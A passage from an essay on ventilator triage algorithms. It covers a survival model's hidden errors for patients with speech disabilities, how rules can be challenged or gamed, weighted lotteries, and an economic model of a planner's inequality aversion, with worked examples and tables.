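But 40 of those patients already had a disability that prevented speech. The model predicted 16 deaths among them, and eight died. It predicted 384 deaths among the other 1,960, and 392 died, so the errors cancel out in the total. The group's records don't mark lifelong speech disabilities, so nobody notices the errors. The test also covers only half of the forecast, because nearly everyone in the records who needed a bed got one, leaving little evidence about survival without a bed.

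Suppose Carla arrives with a coma score of 11. Based on that score, the model forecasts a 60% chance of survival with a bed and 40% without, a gain of 20 points. Another patient, Sam, would gain 30 points, so he ranks first. If staff correct Carla's score to 15 to account for her usual speech, her forecasts become 80% and 45%, and she ranks first with a gain of 35 points. Her sister can get the score corrected with one phone call, so the system passes on individual review. It fails on disability adjustment because the correction depends on her sister calling. Staff should ask about a patient's usual speech before they enter any low coma score.

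If the call comes an hour after Sam gets the bed, the group doesn't move him but promises Carla the next one. Patients stay eight days on average, so five beds become free each day, or about one every five hours. If Carla can wait that long, she gets back what she lost, though whoever was next has to wait longer.

The system does worst at letting people shape and challenge the values behind its ranking rule. One disabled person sits on the drafting committee with twelve doctors and managers. Anyone who thinks the rule itself is unfair can write only to the complaints office, which cannot change it, and no outside body can suspend it.

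### Emergencies, gaming and human judgment

A patient who needs a breathing tube within minutes has no time to appeal, but people can challenge the model and the allocation rule months earlier. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) recommends learning from administrative law, the body of rules for reviewing government decisions. The slower procedures of administrative law would suit a review after a surge, provided the reviewers could change the system before the next one.

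Published rules might also invite gaming. Experts in *Two Means to an End Goal* worried about this and about a flood of appeals. A patient can hardly fake a platelet count, but hospital staff could exploit a loophole. When researchers simulated New York's rule, they counted missing tests as normal, so skipping a blood test could improve a patient's priority. Staff who used the system would soon notice this even if the hospital kept the rule secret, so secrecy would mostly keep patients and researchers from noticing it. Requiring the tests would close the loophole.

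Gaming is a more serious worry in home care, where people might exaggerate their needs if they knew how each answer was scored. An assessor could check their answers against medical records. Too few appeals may be a bigger problem than too many, since so few Medicare Advantage patients challenge refusals.

Some scholars whom Huang and Grote discuss think such demands hold algorithms to a higher standard than human decision-makers. This is a good objection, because doctors can be biased and inconsistent, and Washington's triage teams agreed with one another only moderately. If a model predicted survival better than doctors did for the same patients, without worse errors for disabled people, a hospital would have a strong reason to use it despite its flaws. But none of the ventilator studies made that comparison, and a faulty model can repeat one mistake across a whole state, as Arkansas's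 software did with cerebral palsy. Hospitals should hold doctors to some of the same requirements, starting with a written reason for each choice.

### Lotteries and the cost in lives

Some fairness measures, such as correcting Carla's score, can save lives, but others, such as extra priority for disadvantaged neighbourhoods, can lead to more deaths. Planners should publish an estimate of how each measure would affect the number of deaths, so that people can argue about whether any increase is justified.

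Supporters of lotteries would accept a larger cost. *Understanding the Distributive Equity Framework for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources*, a law review note, explains their view that it is unfair to ask someone with a smaller but real chance of survival to give up all of it for the greater good. A weighted lottery is a compromise that gives likelier survivors better odds. Ben has a 75% chance of surviving on a ventilator and Ann has 50%, so a draw weighted by those chances would pick Ben 60% of the time. Suppose there are 100 such pairs, one ventilator for each pair, and whoever goes without dies:

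| Method | Expected survivors |
|---|---|
| Always choose the likelier survivor | 75 |
| Weighted lottery | 65 |
| Coin toss | 62.5 |

A computer could run a weighted lottery in a second, which answers critics who call such lotteries too complicated for an emergency. The ten extra deaths are a much better objection. If the patients' chances of survival were 52% and 50%, however, a coin toss would lead to only one extra death per 100 pairs. Lotteries are therefore a good way to choose between patients whose forecasts are close, or too unreliable to separate them, but they are hard to justify when a well-tested forecast shows a large difference.

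Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, model a planner whose concern for the worst-off depends on how well society is doing. In good times she gives them more weight, and in a crisis she moves towards saving the most lives. But her choice also affects how well society does. If she saves the most lives only when overall welfare is below some threshold, doing so might lift welfare above it. Her rule would then require her to help the worst-off instead, which might push welfare back below the threshold.

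The economists avoid this circle by requiring the weight and the result to match. In their simplest version, the weight on the worst-off equals the welfare score itself:

Score = (1 − score) × average survival + score × survival of the worst-off

Solving for the score gives average survival ÷ (1 + average survival − survival of the worst-off). In their example, vulnerable patients have a 10% chance of survival, stronger patients have 50%, and a ventilator doubles either chance. With 100 patients and 60 ventilators, the planner's choice depends on how many patients are vulnerable:

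| Vulnerable patients | Survivors, strongest first | Survivors, vulnerable first | Score, strongest first | Score, vulnerable first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 | 72 | 0.458 | 0.474 |
| 30 | 68 | 56 | 0.430 | 0.412 |

With ten vulnerable patients, she accepts four fewer survivors to raise the weakest patients' chances from 10% to 20%. With 30, the same improvement would mean 12 fewer survivors, so she treats the strongest first.

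This is a consistent way to write down the shift that crisis standards make, but it doesn't prove that the shift is right. Echenique and colleagues also describe the opposite planner, who favours the worst-off more as conditions get worse, and suggest she might give a new vaccine to the most vulnerable first. Their triage planner judges fairness only by the patient with the lowest chance. If there aren't enough ventilators for every vulnerable patient, treating some of them doesn't raise that lowest chance, so she gives them no extra priority.

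The conflict also depends on assuming that a ventilator doubles everyone's chance of survival, so the strongest patients always gain the most. Frank is an exception, because a ventilator would raise his chance from 5% to 60%. He is worse off than Erin without treatment and gains more from it, so a planner who wanted to save the most lives and one who wanted to help the worst-off would both choose him.
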